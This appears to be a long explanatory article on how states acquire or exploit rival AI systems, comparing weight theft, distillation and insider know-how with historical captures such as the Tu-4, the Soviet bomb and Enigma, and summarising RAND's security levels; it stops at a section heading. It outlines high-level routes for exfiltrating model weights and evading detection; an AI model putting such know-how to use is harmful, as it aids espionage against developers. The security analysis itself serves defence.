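# Acquiring and exploiting an adversary's advanced AI system

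## What counts as acquiring an adversary's AI system

Acquiring an adversary's AI system means gaining a lasting ability to use, imitate or rebuild a system developed by a rival state or a company there, without the owner's consent. A state can do this by stealing the system's files, training an imitation on its answers, taking in people who worked on it, or capturing it in war. This is a form of what armed forces call foreign materiel exploitation, the study and use of an adversary's equipment after obtaining it. Here, "captor" means the state that ends up with the system, by whatever route, and "owner" means the state or company it came from.

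It is usually easy to say whether a state has acquired older equipment, such as an adversary's radar. This is harder with an AI system, because its parts are kept in different places and have different uses, and a captor will often get only some of them.

### The parts of an AI system

The core of an AI system is its model, a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Current models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple connected processing units. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that determines how strongly one unit influences the next. During training, a program runs the network on an enormous number of examples, measures the errors and repeatedly adjusts the weights a little to reduce them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts the first and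 largest stage of training at weeks or months of work on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A second stage, post-training, refines the model for particular uses. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model.

Moonshot AI's model card *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion weights. They take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to the chip maker AMD's guide *Day 0 Kimi-K3 Inference Deployment* (2026), so the file would fit on a portable hard drive.

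A weights file can't run without software that matches the model's architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections that the developers chose before training. Other software is built around the model, including a chat window, filters that block harmful requests, and "scaffolding" that lets the model plan and use tools such as a web browser. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* therefore distinguishes a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with an interface, web access and other components.

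Training data is the text, images and other material from which the model learned. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND (2024), points out that developers often scrape this data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so the owner has less control over it than over the weights.

Acquiring an adversary's know-how also counts. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "algorithmic insights" for new techniques, methods and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. An insight may concern architecture, data cleaning, post-training or running a finished model efficiently. Insights range from ideas that can be explained in a few sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code. They are held in code, documents and people's heads, often in all three. For language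 models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, such improvements together halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

The last two components, computing hardware and staff, are physical. Training a model takes computing hardware, and running it, which engineers call inference, takes less. Staff keep the machines and software working, and research staff decide what to try next. Staff matter even when the model is free to download. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest published models still take substantial computing power and technical expertise to run and adapt.

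### From querying a system to building its successor

The most useful way to describe an acquisition is by what the captor can do afterwards. The captor may be able to query the system (send it questions and read the answers), imitate it, run it on its own machines, modify it by further training, or build a successor model that draws on how the owner made the original.

Imitation works through distillation. A developer collects many questions, has a strong model (the "teacher") answer them, and trains another model (the "student") to produce similar answers. The student's weights differ from the teacher's, but it comes to behave like the teacher on that sort of question. Developers routinely distil their own models to get cheaper ones. Distillation can require few examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000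 examples from a leading one. In such cases, the students are already trained and pick up a further skill. Because distillation needs an existing teacher, it cannot directly raise the best available performance.

| What the captor can do | Weights | Code and architecture | Training data | Algorithmic insights | Hardware | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | No | No | No | No | Any networked computer | A user |
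| Imitate | Its own student model's | Its own | The owner's outputs | Mostly public methods | Enough to train the student | Training engineers |
| Run | Yes | Yes, or a rebuilt equivalent | No | No | Enough to hold the whole model | Engineers who can serve it |
| Modify | Yes | Yes, plus training code | Some, for the new purpose | Mostly public methods | Usually more than for running | Engineers who can fine-tune |
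| Build a successor | Helpful | Training code | Yes, in bulk | Yes | A large training cluster | A research team |

Running a model is far easier than making one. In RAND's 2024 figures, which are for older models, training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while processing a thousand tokens (the word fragments in which such models handle text) cost less than half a cent. RAND counted only two prerequisites for using stolen weights, computing power for inference and knowledge of the architecture, and a thief might be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the weights. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post that its author calls hastily written, agrees about the architecture but adds that a thief would learn little else about how the developer made the model. One commenter on the post sensibly notes that a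 bare list of numbers is harder to interpret than a file that also records the model's structure.

A captor doesn't have to go through the rows of the table in order, and can reach the bottom row without ever accessing the owner's weights. A weights file gives what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call "immediate, deployable capability", and a captor could run the model for years without learning how to build the next one. Algorithmic insights don't include a model, but they give an advantage in building models that carries over from one generation to the next, provided the captor has the chips, data and engineers to exploit it.

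Querying an adversary's AI system seems too little to count as acquiring it, because any customer can query a commercial model, and the owner can watch the questions and close the account. A reasonable test is what the captor could still do after the owner found out and cut every account and connection. A student model, a copied weights file or a training recipe would still work, while a state that had only queried the system would lose the use of it and keep only the old answers, which may be valuable.

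### Copying and seizing

Someone who takes an AI system's weights makes a copy. The owner's original keeps working exactly as before, but the owner loses exclusivity. When a pilot defects with his aircraft, by contrast, the owner loses the aircraft itself and probably knows it by that evening.

Four of the six components (weights, code, data and insights) can be copied, so a captor can acquire them without depriving the owner of them. The other two are chips and people. A captor that takes a rack of servers or persuades an engineer to emigrate does deprive the owner of them, though the engineer's former colleagues still know most of what he knows.

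An owner may also fail to notice that its model has been copied. RAND noted that the leading models' files are so large that their theft is easier to spot than that of a short document, but this helps only if somebody is monitoring the network. A steady connection of one gigabit per second would carry the 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3 in about three and a half hours. Once the copy is outside, the owner has very little evidence of it. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train a model to give a telltale response to a secret passphrase, then try the passphrase on any suspicious service. This could work against a thief who offers the model to the public, but not against a state that keeps its copy on a closed government network, where the owner can't test it.

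The owner cannot meaningfully recover a stolen model, because finding and deleting one copy does not prove that there isn't another. The captor can also run as many copies at once as it has chips for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the operator of a closed model can send a correction to every user at once. A stolen copy does not receive these corrections or any of the owner's other later work, so it stays as it was on the day of the theft unless the captor improves it.

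A captor may well turn a captured model into something different. The Lieber Institute's *From War Booty to War Learning* (2026), an essay by the military law scholar Samuel White, contrasts a captured tank, which remains recognisably the same after repairs and upgrades, with a captured model, which the new holder can retrain on its own data and build into quite different weapons. White thinks the model's military value may even grow "exponentially" after capture. He gives no example, and "exponentially" is too strong, but a captor can turn a model into a much wider range of things than it can an aircraft.

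### Sabotage, spying with AI, and open-weight models

Security specialists distinguish between the confidentiality of an asset (nobody else gets it), its integrity (nobody tampers with it) and its availability (it works when the owner needs it). Acquisition is a loss of confidentiality, while sabotage attacks integrity or availability. A missile that burns down a data centre, for example, hurts the owner but gives the attacker no new abilities. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make the same distinction in their study, which covers theft, leakage and unauthorised replication and discusses tampering only where it bears on these. In practice, one intruder may both steal and sabotage a system, and an owner who expects a theft might doctor the copy he expects to lose.

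Using AI to spy is also different, because the AI is the tool. An intelligence service that uses an AI agent to break into a foreign ministry and copy its papers has acquired the papers, not an AI system. If the agent steals a rival's model weights, the operation does count as acquiring an AI system.

Open-weight models are harder to classify. Tse and colleagues define an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone can download, usually without the training data or the full training pipeline. Moonshot AI has published both the weights and the code of *Kimi K3* under its own licence. An American agency with the right machines could therefore run and modify a leading Chinese model now, with about the same technical access as if it had stolen the weights. The difference is that Moonshot consented. It gave up its exclusivity deliberately and permanently, because a developer cannot close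 a model after releasing its weights. A user who breaks the licence may have a legal problem, but still hasn't obtained anything the developer was keeping back. Judging whether a foreign model can be trusted is much the same problem whether a state downloaded it or stole it.

### Four hard cases

A state that steals a model's weights also needs hardware and software to run them. According to AMD's guide, its engineers ran one instance of Kimi K3 on eight data-centre accelerators with 288 gibibytes of fast memory each. The weights alone fill about two thirds of the combined memory. The model uses only 16 of its 896 "experts", or specialised sub-networks, for any one token, but different tokens use different experts, so the machines must keep all of them in memory. AMD also supplies a ready-made software package and settings for it. A thief who took only the weights of a closed model would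 have to write the equivalent.

A state in this position has acquired a component but can't yet use it for anything in the table. Getting the hardware for a single instance is fairly easy, since eight accelerators make up one server, which a government might buy, rent or borrow. Getting enough for a service with thousands of users is much harder, and AMD's guide includes no claims about speed. This seems to be an incomplete acquisition that the captor can finish later, though the model will be older by then.

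A drone whose model runs in a distant data centre is nearly the opposite case. The captor clearly has a piece of enemy equipment, with an airframe, sensors, a radio and perhaps a small onboard model for simple tasks. The Lieber Institute essay observes that when the models run in the cloud, such a platform may hold only a fraction of the capability that produces the military effect. While the link stays open, the captor might be able to query the distant model, but that ends when the owner revokes the drone's credentials. By the test of the following day, the captor has acquired only the drone and any small model on board. Soldiers who captured a server room that held such models could acquire several deployable models without capturing any weapons.

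An engineer who leaves with know-how takes no file, and the owner's systems may record nothing unusual. According to RAND, an architecture is small enough to memorise, and some of the most valuable insights would fit into a casual conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the value of such know-how with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it further. An adversary that learned the method before its publication would have gained no new model to run, but it could have improved every large language model it trained from then on.

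An engineer who takes the training recipe to a new employer gives that employer an acquisition of the kind that helps to build a successor. Its extent depends on the employer, because without chips, data and other engineers, the recipe is of little use except to pass on to someone better equipped. It is harder to decide where to draw the line, since every engineer who changes jobs takes skill along. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues exclude general knowledge of machine learning that is already public, and the same exclusion works here. An engineer has taken something from the owner if they know which unpublished training method worked and which ten failed, but not if they only understand how neural networks learn.

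The model trained on a rival's outputs is the most disputable of the four. On the test used here, it counts as an acquisition of some of the system's abilities if the owner had forbidden the practice. It may not acquire them all, because the new model learns only from the answers its maker thought to collect. One could argue that the maker has acquired nothing and has merely studied a product that was on sale, since it never held the rival's weights and may have paid for every answer. But the new model keeps working after the owner closes the account, and its maker can run, modify and copy it freely. RAND listed mimicry of a model's weights alongside theft and copying among the risks it would study.

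## What past captures and defections gave the side that gained them

Historians have had decades to work out what states gained by acquiring each other's older technology, so those cases are a fair guide to what an acquisition can yield. The main ones date from 1941 to 1976. In some, the captor gained a weapon it could manufacture. In others, it gained knowledge of a design, access to an adversary's secrets, a more accurate picture of a threat, or skilled people. These categories overlap a little, since a captured aircraft can be both copied and flown against in training. The time and money needed to make the gains useful varied widely.

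### Working copies: the Tu-4 bomber and the K-13 missile

On 29 July 1944 an American B-29 bomber with electrical trouble landed at Vladivostok after a raid on Manchuria. Its captain assumed he could repair it, refuel and fly home, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R.* But the Soviet Union was still fighting Germany and didn't want to provoke Japan, so it interned the crew and kept the aircraft. Two more B-29s soon landed at Vladivostok, and a fourth crashed nearby.

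The B-29 had pressurised crew compartments and remotely controlled guns that analogue computers helped to aim. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) puts the cost of the programme at about $3 billion, more than the Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union had no comparable bomber. Andrei Tupolev was designing one with similar characteristics, but the Soviet government dropped that project in June 1945, the Federation of American Scientists notes, in favour of an exact copy of the B-29, and Stalin allowed two years for the work.

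Tupolev's engineers took one B-29 apart, kept a second as a reference and flew the third. They measured, weighed and photographed every piece and analysed its material. Much of the trouble came from ordinary things such as aluminium sheet. Soviet mills couldn't roll it to American thicknesses, so an engineer had to work out for each part whether a slightly thicker or thinner sheet would do. The finished aircraft, the Tu-4, still came within one per cent of its target weight. Plastics and synthetic fabrics were harder, and the gun-aiming system needed switches unknown to Soviet industry. The engines gave less trouble, because Soviet factories had built American Wright engines under licence for years and had a suitable engine of their own.

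The first Tu-4 flew in May 1947, and three appeared at a Moscow air show that August. Western observers at first hoped these were the three interned originals, but a passenger version of the aircraft also flew past. By 1950 Soviet regiments had more than 270 Tu-4s, and in October 1951 one of them carried out the first Soviet airdrop of an atomic bomb.

Copying the B-29 probably saved the Soviet Union a few years at most. Soviet air commanders knew that a new heavy bomber of their own wouldn't enter service until the early 1950s, according to *An American in Moscow*, an article from Ingenium, Canada's national science museums. By then the copy, the Tu-4, was becoming obsolete because piston-engined bombers were vulnerable to jet fighters, as the Korean War was showing. *Carbon Copy Bomber* gives more weight to the effect on Soviet industry, where hundreds of factories and dozens of research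 institutes had to learn to make modern parts. That seems right insofar as factories that can make a B-29's parts can go on to make better ones.

Copying the Sidewinder, an American missile that homes on the heat of an aircraft's engine, was a much smaller job. The War Zone's *The Legendary Sidewinder Missile Made Its First Kill Over The Taiwan Strait* recounts that in 1958 Taiwan became the first foreign country to receive the missile, and its pilots fired some at Chinese fighters over the Taiwan Strait. By the usual account, one lodged in a Chinese fighter without exploding, and China passed it to the Soviet Union. Soviet engineers had a copy, the K-13, in service by the early 1960s. The Sidewinder's deliberately simple design must have helped.

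Copying like this may have become harder since. Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that weapons have grown so complex that imitation no longer saves time or money. They contrast Imperial Germany, which built a battleship to rival Britain's *Dreadnought*, with China, which has struggled to bring its jet fighters up to American standards. Having the data evidently isn't enough. Ingenium mentions signs that China downloaded a good deal of information about the American F-35 fighter in 2007, but ranks the results far below the Tu-4 as a feat of reverse engineering.

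### Design knowledge: the Soviet atomic bomb

Soviet intelligence knew about Western work on an atomic bomb almost four years before the first one exploded. In the autumn of 1941 John Cairncross, a British official who spied for Moscow, passed on a secret British report which concluded that a bomb was possible with about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium. The report led to nothing at first, according to the historian David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb* (*David Holloway's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). German armies were advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, thought the material from his British agents was too good to be true.

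Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942 and made it a crash programme only after Hiroshima. By then his scientists had far more information, because Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, and Theodore Hall, a young American one, had been passing secrets from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb. In June 1945 Fuchs gave the Soviets a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, according to the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995).

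That bomb worked by implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until a nuclear chain reaction runs through it. The Americans had first planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another, as in a gun, but plutonium atoms split spontaneously too often for that method to work. Soviet physicists had no plutonium to measure, and Holloway says the intelligence about this problem was entirely new to them. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, followed the American design. Yulii Khariton, the head of the Soviet weapons laboratory, told Holloway that he and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, chose to copy it because they were under pressure to be quick.

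Historians disagree about how much time the spies saved. According to *Stalin & the Bomb* (Carnegie Quarterly, 1995), a summary of Holloway's book, the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence, so the spies would have saved it two or three years. Experts cited in a profile of Fuchs by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History put the saving at one to two years. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, told the same museum that he wasn't sure the spies had saved very much time at all (*Alex Wellerstein's Interview*, 2013).

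These estimates are hard to reconcile partly because a bomb needs both a design and nuclear material, and the material seems to have taken longer to obtain. In August 1945, according to Holloway, the Soviet Union didn't know where it would get its uranium. Kurchatov first gave 1947 as the date for a bomb, but that date slipped by two years, and at one point the engineers had to shut down their first plutonium reactor for a year. According to official figures, more than 600,000 people worked on the project in 1951. About half of them were prospecting for or mining uranium, while only about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory, the enrichment plants and the plutonium works combined.

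If the plutonium would have arrived in 1949 in any case, the stolen design saved time only to the extent that Soviet designers would have needed more than four years to find their own. They might well have needed longer, since they could easily have tried the gun method first, which would not have worked with plutonium. But captured uranium compares well with the spying as a way of saving time. In 1945 Khariton and a colleague found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov reckoned that this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor.

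Some of the intelligence the spies supplied lost its value because Beria distrusted it. A former KGB officer, in a letter quoted in Carnegie Quarterly, recalled that Beria suspected the enemy of luring the Soviet Union into huge spending on work with no future. According to a review of Holloway's book in The Independent, Beria threatened an adviser and the adviser's colleagues with "the cellar" if the reports proved false. His fear was reasonable enough, since British intelligence was feeding Germany false reports at the time through the captured agents of its Double-Cross system.

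Beria had all the stolen American findings checked. Wellerstein describes how Beria set two teams of scientists, neither aware of the other, to work on the same question, then made them explain any differences. Beria's officials also rewrote American findings as the work of an unfamiliar Soviet laboratory and asked the scientists to assess them. Almost nobody in the project knew that any of the findings were stolen. The scientists ended up repeating the American experiments and recreating the data, which gave Beria reliable answers but took a long time.

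Kurchatov, who knew about the intelligence, was more enthusiastic and wrote that it had let his researchers bypass many laborious phases of the problem. He and Wellerstein may both be right, since Kurchatov could use the intelligence to choose which directions to pursue, but his colleagues still had to do the measurements. The most useful single piece of information was that an atomic bomb worked, which was public knowledge after August 1945.

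### Why a blueprint was not enough

One explanation for the slow use of Fuchs's material is that much of the skill needed to build a bomb is tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) describes this as knowledge people carry in themselves that words, equations and diagrams don't capture. For example, most people who can ride a bicycle couldn't write instructions that would teach somebody else to ride. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi point out in their newspaper article that the Soviet copy took four years, slightly longer than the original, although Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe. Britain also took longer than the Manhattan Project, even though British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

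The four years are rather weak evidence for tacit knowledge. The Soviet Union had just lost some 26 million people and had to build a nuclear industry from almost nothing, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge the effort that plutonium required.

A better test came in the United States. The historian Michael Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), describes how the government founded a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, in 1952. Its designers could read everything that Los Alamos had written down, and they worked in the same country with comparable funding. Their first two tests failed, and one explosion was too weak to bring down the tower holding the device. This comparison is also imperfect, because the Livermore designers were trying new materials and methods, while the Soviet team copied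 a proven design and succeeded at the first attempt. Written knowledge may help much more with repeating a design than with improving on it.

Dennis also mentions reports that China gave Pakistan bomb blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982. If the reports are true, Pakistan had both the design and the scarce material, but he thinks they hardly sped up its programme because its engineers still had to learn how to build a bomb. Overall, he thinks a lack of tacit knowledge seldom stops a weapons programme, but causes more early failures, raises costs and delays the weapon.

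Tacit knowledge doesn't always stay tacit. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but later anyone could buy a machine that did it. Nuclear weapons design never reached that point. The American laboratories needed about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a designer, and even at the height of the Cold War only about fifty people had that level of skill.

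### Access to secrets: the naval Enigma

German submarines in the Second World War enciphered their radio messages with Enigma, a machine whose rotating wheels replaced each letter with another. British codebreakers already understood the machine but lacked its changing settings and the codebooks that operators used with it, so the papers on board a submarine were more useful to them than the machine.

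In May 1941 a British boarding party took an Enigma machine and a valuable set of codebooks from the German submarine U-110. Early in 1942 German submarines in the Atlantic began using an Enigma with a fourth wheel, and for most of that year Britain couldn't read their messages. In October 1942 sailors from HMS *Petard* boarded the sinking U-559 in the Mediterranean, and two of them drowned while recovering its papers. The papers included the codebook for short weather reports, which let the codebreakers guess the exact wording of some enciphered messages and helped them work back to the Enigma settings. They were reading the Atlantic traffic again by the middle of December, about six weeks after the capture.

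All of this depended on Germany not finding out, because a new codebook could undo the gain overnight. The British hurried U-110's surviving crew below deck before they could see the boarding. The submarine then sank under tow, which was lucky because it would have been hard to hide in a British harbour. Commanders also had to give up some uses of the decrypted messages to protect the secret. Before attacking a ship they had found through one, they would often send an aircraft to "discover" it, so that the Germans would blame the aircraft. German officers became suspicious more than once, but their investigators concluded that Enigma was safe.

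### A corrected threat estimate: the MiG-21 and the MiG-25

In August 1966 Munir Redfa, an Iraqi pilot, flew his Soviet-built MiG-21 fighter to Israel in a defection that Israeli intelligence had arranged. The United States later borrowed the aircraft for tests under the name HAVE DOUGHNUT. Aviation Archives' *The U. S. Air Force "Have Doughnut" Project* (2018) quotes the official report, which dates the loan from 23 January to 8 April 1968. Pilots flew the MiG 102 times over 40 flying days before the United States returned it. The aim was to learn how to fight the aircraft, not to build a copy. According to the National Archives' *Throw a Nickel on the Grass and Have a Doughnut*, the tests pitted it against similar American aircraft in simulated combat to find limitations that pilots could exploit.

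Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Have Doughnut* reports that the tests found weaknesses in the MiG. The gunsight's aiming point drifted off the bottom of the windscreen when the pilot followed a target in a turn of more than three g (three times the force of gravity). The MiG also lost a lot of speed in hard turns, but at these lower speeds it could turn more tightly than comparable American fighters. An American pilot who knew this could avoid a turning fight or end it early. The tests mostly confirmed what American intelligence had already published about the aircraft, so much of the gain came from having more confidence in existing estimates and working out how to act on them.

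On 6 September 1976 the Soviet pilot Viktor Belenko landed a MiG-25 at Hakodate in Japan, overran the runway and asked for asylum in the United States (Facts on File, *MiG-25 Pilot Defects*, 1976). The aircraft turned out to be a heavy interceptor, largely steel, that Soviet designers had built to climb and catch high-flying bombers. It was extremely fast, but it wasn't the agile fighter Western analysts had feared. HistoryNet describes its radar as powerful but built with vacuum tubes, with a range of barely 56 miles. The radar couldn't detect anything below about 500 metres, so a bomber could fly underneath its coverage.

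The American Defense Intelligence Agency's first technical account of the MiG-25, Chevalier's *Special Equipment Exploitation Report MiG-25/FOXBAT* (1976), is dated 24 September, only eighteen days after the aircraft landed in Japan. It drew on information from the Japanese forces and a hands-on inspection by Americans, and covered the structure, engines and electronics. According to a White House file at the Ford Library, some requirements would go unmet because they needed detailed testing and laboratory work that nobody was planning to do. Japan returned the aircraft to the Soviet Union in crates that November.

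The Soviet Union knew exactly what it had lost, and over the next few years it gave the MiG-25 a new radar and other new electronics, so some of what Belenko brought was out of date fairly soon. But Western analysts had misjudged the airframe and the aircraft's intended purpose, and the Soviet Union couldn't change those as easily.

### People: Operations Paperclip and Osoaviakhim

After Germany's defeat, the victors competed for its specialists. Under Operation Paperclip, the United States brought over more than 1,500 German scientists, engineers and technicians, including Wernher von Braun and much of the team behind the V-2 ballistic missile. In October 1946, Soviet forces rounded up more than 2,000 specialists within hours in Operation Osoaviakhim and sent them east by train with their families.

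The American army kept von Braun's group together, and the group designed the Redstone missile and later, at NASA, the Saturn V moon rocket. The Soviet Union mostly kept its German rocket engineers apart from its own, gave them problems to solve, and sent them home in the 1950s. The Germans helped Soviet engineers reproduce the V-2 but had little part in later Soviet rockets. The comparison is imperfect because the United States had recruited the most senior people. Still, an engineer who works inside a programme for twenty years can pass on more than one who is kept apart and answers written questions.

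Holloway cites a figure of about 200 people taken from Germany for the Soviet atomic project. Most of the leading German nuclear scientists had already gone west to avoid being taken. Those who went to the Soviet Union included Nikolaus Riehl, an expert in making uranium metal who had been born in Saint Petersburg. He became a key figure in the plant that supplied metal for the Soviet reactors, and after the 1949 test he was the only German to become a Hero of Socialist Labour. The project badly needed his skill and couldn't get it from a blueprint of the bomb. American physicists had already found that written descriptions weren't enough to build cyclotrons, the first atom-smashing machines. Dennis says that in the 1930s laboratories often couldn't get one to work from the published papers, and succeeded once they hired a student of its inventor.

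### What decided the yield

Putting the dates side by side shows how much the time from acquisition to first result varied.

| What the captor obtained | When | First clear result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiG-25 and its pilot | September 1976 | First American technical report | 18 days |
| Codebook from U-559 | October 1942 | Atlantic submarine messages readable again | About 6 weeks |
| MiG-21 on loan to the United States | January 1968 | Flight tests complete | 11 weeks |
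| First B-29 to land at Vladivostok | July 1944 | First flight of the Tu-4 | 2 years 10 months |
| Fuchs's description of the plutonium bomb | June 1945 | First Soviet atomic test | 4 years 2 months |

The results that came within weeks were information, while those that took years had to be manufactured, which depended on industrial capacity. The Soviet Union could copy the B-29 because it already had a large aircraft industry and a dictator willing to commit all of it to one design. It built its first atomic bomb when it had enough plutonium.

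Tacit knowledge mattered most when the recipient had a description but no working example. Tupolev's engineers could remeasure the reference aircraft whenever they needed to, but Khariton's had no American bomb to take apart.

A captor could keep using what it had gained as long as the owner didn't know about the loss, as with Enigma. But hiding the gain from the captor's own people limited its use. Kurchatov had to pass off stolen results as his own suggestions, so colleagues who could have used the originals never saw them. Holloway says this practice earned Kurchatov a great reputation for scientific intuition.

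Codebooks lost their value when Germany replaced them, and a bomber lost its value over some years as fighters improved. The atomic bomb design lost hardly any value and was still well worth having when the Soviet Union tested its bomb four years after Hiroshima.

### Where the lessons carry over to AI

Industrial capacity matters much less for copying a model than it did for copying a bomber. Nearly all the effort behind the Tu-4 went into manufacturing a copy of the B-29, whereas copying a weights file takes almost no effort. A captor with stolen weights can use the model directly, much as Soviet crews flew the captured B-29 *Ramp Tramp* for test work for almost a decade. Unlike those crews, who had only one aircraft, the captor can run as many copies as its chips allow.

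Advanced chips play much the same part in AI as uranium did in the Soviet bomb project. A state that has a training recipe but no large cluster of chips is in Khariton's position in 1946, with a good design but no material for it. General Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, tried to buy up the world's known uranium, but according to Wellerstein this failed because uranium was far more common than anyone had thought. The Soviet Union found low-grade ore at home and used forced labour to mine it. An important difference is that advanced chips can't be mined, so their owner may have a better chance of withholding them than Groves had with uranium.

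How much tacit knowledge matters depends on what the captor took. A captor can use stolen weights without the skill that went into training them. Fuchs's sketch is a poor analogy for stolen weights, because it described a bomb that still had to be built, but it is quite a good analogy for stolen algorithmic insights. A captor that learns a rival's training method will probably still have failed runs and long delays, as the Livermore designers did, especially if it wants to go beyond what the owner achieved. Engineers who know why earlier runs failed are then very valuable, as Riehl was.

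Tacit knowledge may be a weaker barrier in AI than it was in bomb design, for two reasons. Developers publish a lot of their software, so part of the craft is already built into tools that others can use, as happened with the polymerase chain reaction. A capable model can also help with the engineering itself, which a captured B-29 could not do for Tupolev. It is unclear how far a stolen model could make up for missing experts, and the historical cases don't help answer that question.

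Keeping the capture secret from the owner is less essential with stolen weights than it was with Enigma. Germany could have ended Britain's access by changing its codes and procedures, but an owner that discovers the theft of its weights can't make the copy stop working. Secrecy matters more if the captor studies its copy and finds an input that reliably makes the rival's system fail. The owner could retrain the system to remove that weakness once it noticed, so the captor would have to ration its use of the input, as British commanders rationed their use of decrypts. Secrecy at home has the same drawback as before. If only a handful of cleared people may touch a stolen model, the engineers who could learn most from it will have to work without it, much as Kurchatov's colleagues worked without the intelligence he saw.

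AI systems become outdated much faster than bombers did, which reduces the value of slow forms of exploitation in particular. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that, for language models up to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, after the two years Tupolev took, the owner could have reached the same performance with an eighth of the computing power, and would no doubt have built something better with the rest. Running stolen weights at once avoids most of this delay, unlike spending two years reproducing a stolen method.

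The MiG tests may be the closest precedent, though a captured model is in some ways easier to study than a captured aircraft. The Americans had 102 flights and had to return the MiG-21 intact. A captor can ask a model millions of questions, run many copies at once, and deliberately damage one and reload it from the file. But the MiG-21 in Israel was much the same aircraft as those in enemy squadrons, whereas a stolen model may lack the tools and filters that surround the original, and its owner may have moved on to a newer version. A captor could therefore measure its copy precisely and still misjudge the system it will face.

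A side can also learn a lot without acquiring anything. The bombing of Hiroshima showed Stalin that an atomic bomb was possible, and a public demonstration of a new AI ability shows every rival laboratory that the problem can be solved. Any estimate of what a theft would add should account for what rivals can learn this way.

Beria's worry also applies to stolen AI systems, but his remedy only partly does. If a stolen training method looks suspicious, the captor can test it on a small model, much as Soviet physicists repeated American measurements. They could check Fuchs's figures because those figures described nature. The captor can't check stolen weights this way, because the weights are whatever the owner's training happened to produce, and no independent experiment can establish what any one of them should have been.

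## How AI systems are taken in peacetime

A state that wants a rival's AI system in peacetime can steal the weights, get the methods from people who know them, or train its own model on the system's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic has described large distillation campaigns in some detail, and an American jury has convicted an engineer of stealing know-how for China's benefit. There is much less public evidence of stolen weights, and most of what anyone can say about that route concerns how hard it would be.

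### RAND's five security levels

The usual measure of that difficulty is a scale that RAND published in 2024. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from national security agencies, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways an attacker could get a model's weights. These range from exploiting unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, armed break-ins and a military takeover. RAND then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of attacker each should stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions of the attackers, with rough limits on the people, time and money behind a single operation.

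| Level | Attacker it should stop | People and time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies on a standard operation | 100 people, a year | $10 million |
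| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion |

An insider needs far less money than the table allows for SL3, because he already has access.

The most important boundary here is between SL3 and SL4, where the attacker becomes a state. A state agency has legal cover, can tap communications networks, and may know of software flaws that nobody else has found. RAND estimates that the top countries can run SL4 operations more than 100 times a year. A developer that secures its systems only to SL3 is therefore exposed to fairly routine espionage as well as rare all-out efforts.

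Each level adds to the measures of the one below. At SL2, a developer keeps its weights only on servers, not on laptops, and tracks every copy. At SL3, even authorised staff can reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard, and the developer runs a programme to detect disloyal employees. SL4 requires four independent layers of security and "confidential computing", which keeps data encrypted while a chip works on it. SL5 requires eight layers, and the weights sit on a completely isolated network except when customers are using the model. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is a first attempt to set out what an SL5 data centre would need.

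A rating on this scale is an informed judgement, not a measurement. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the higher levels. Some thought that the SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some also wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen employees at most, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. A single rating also hides weak spots, because a developer can have excellent protection against hackers and still be vulnerable to an engineer who takes a bribe.

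### Where the leading companies stand

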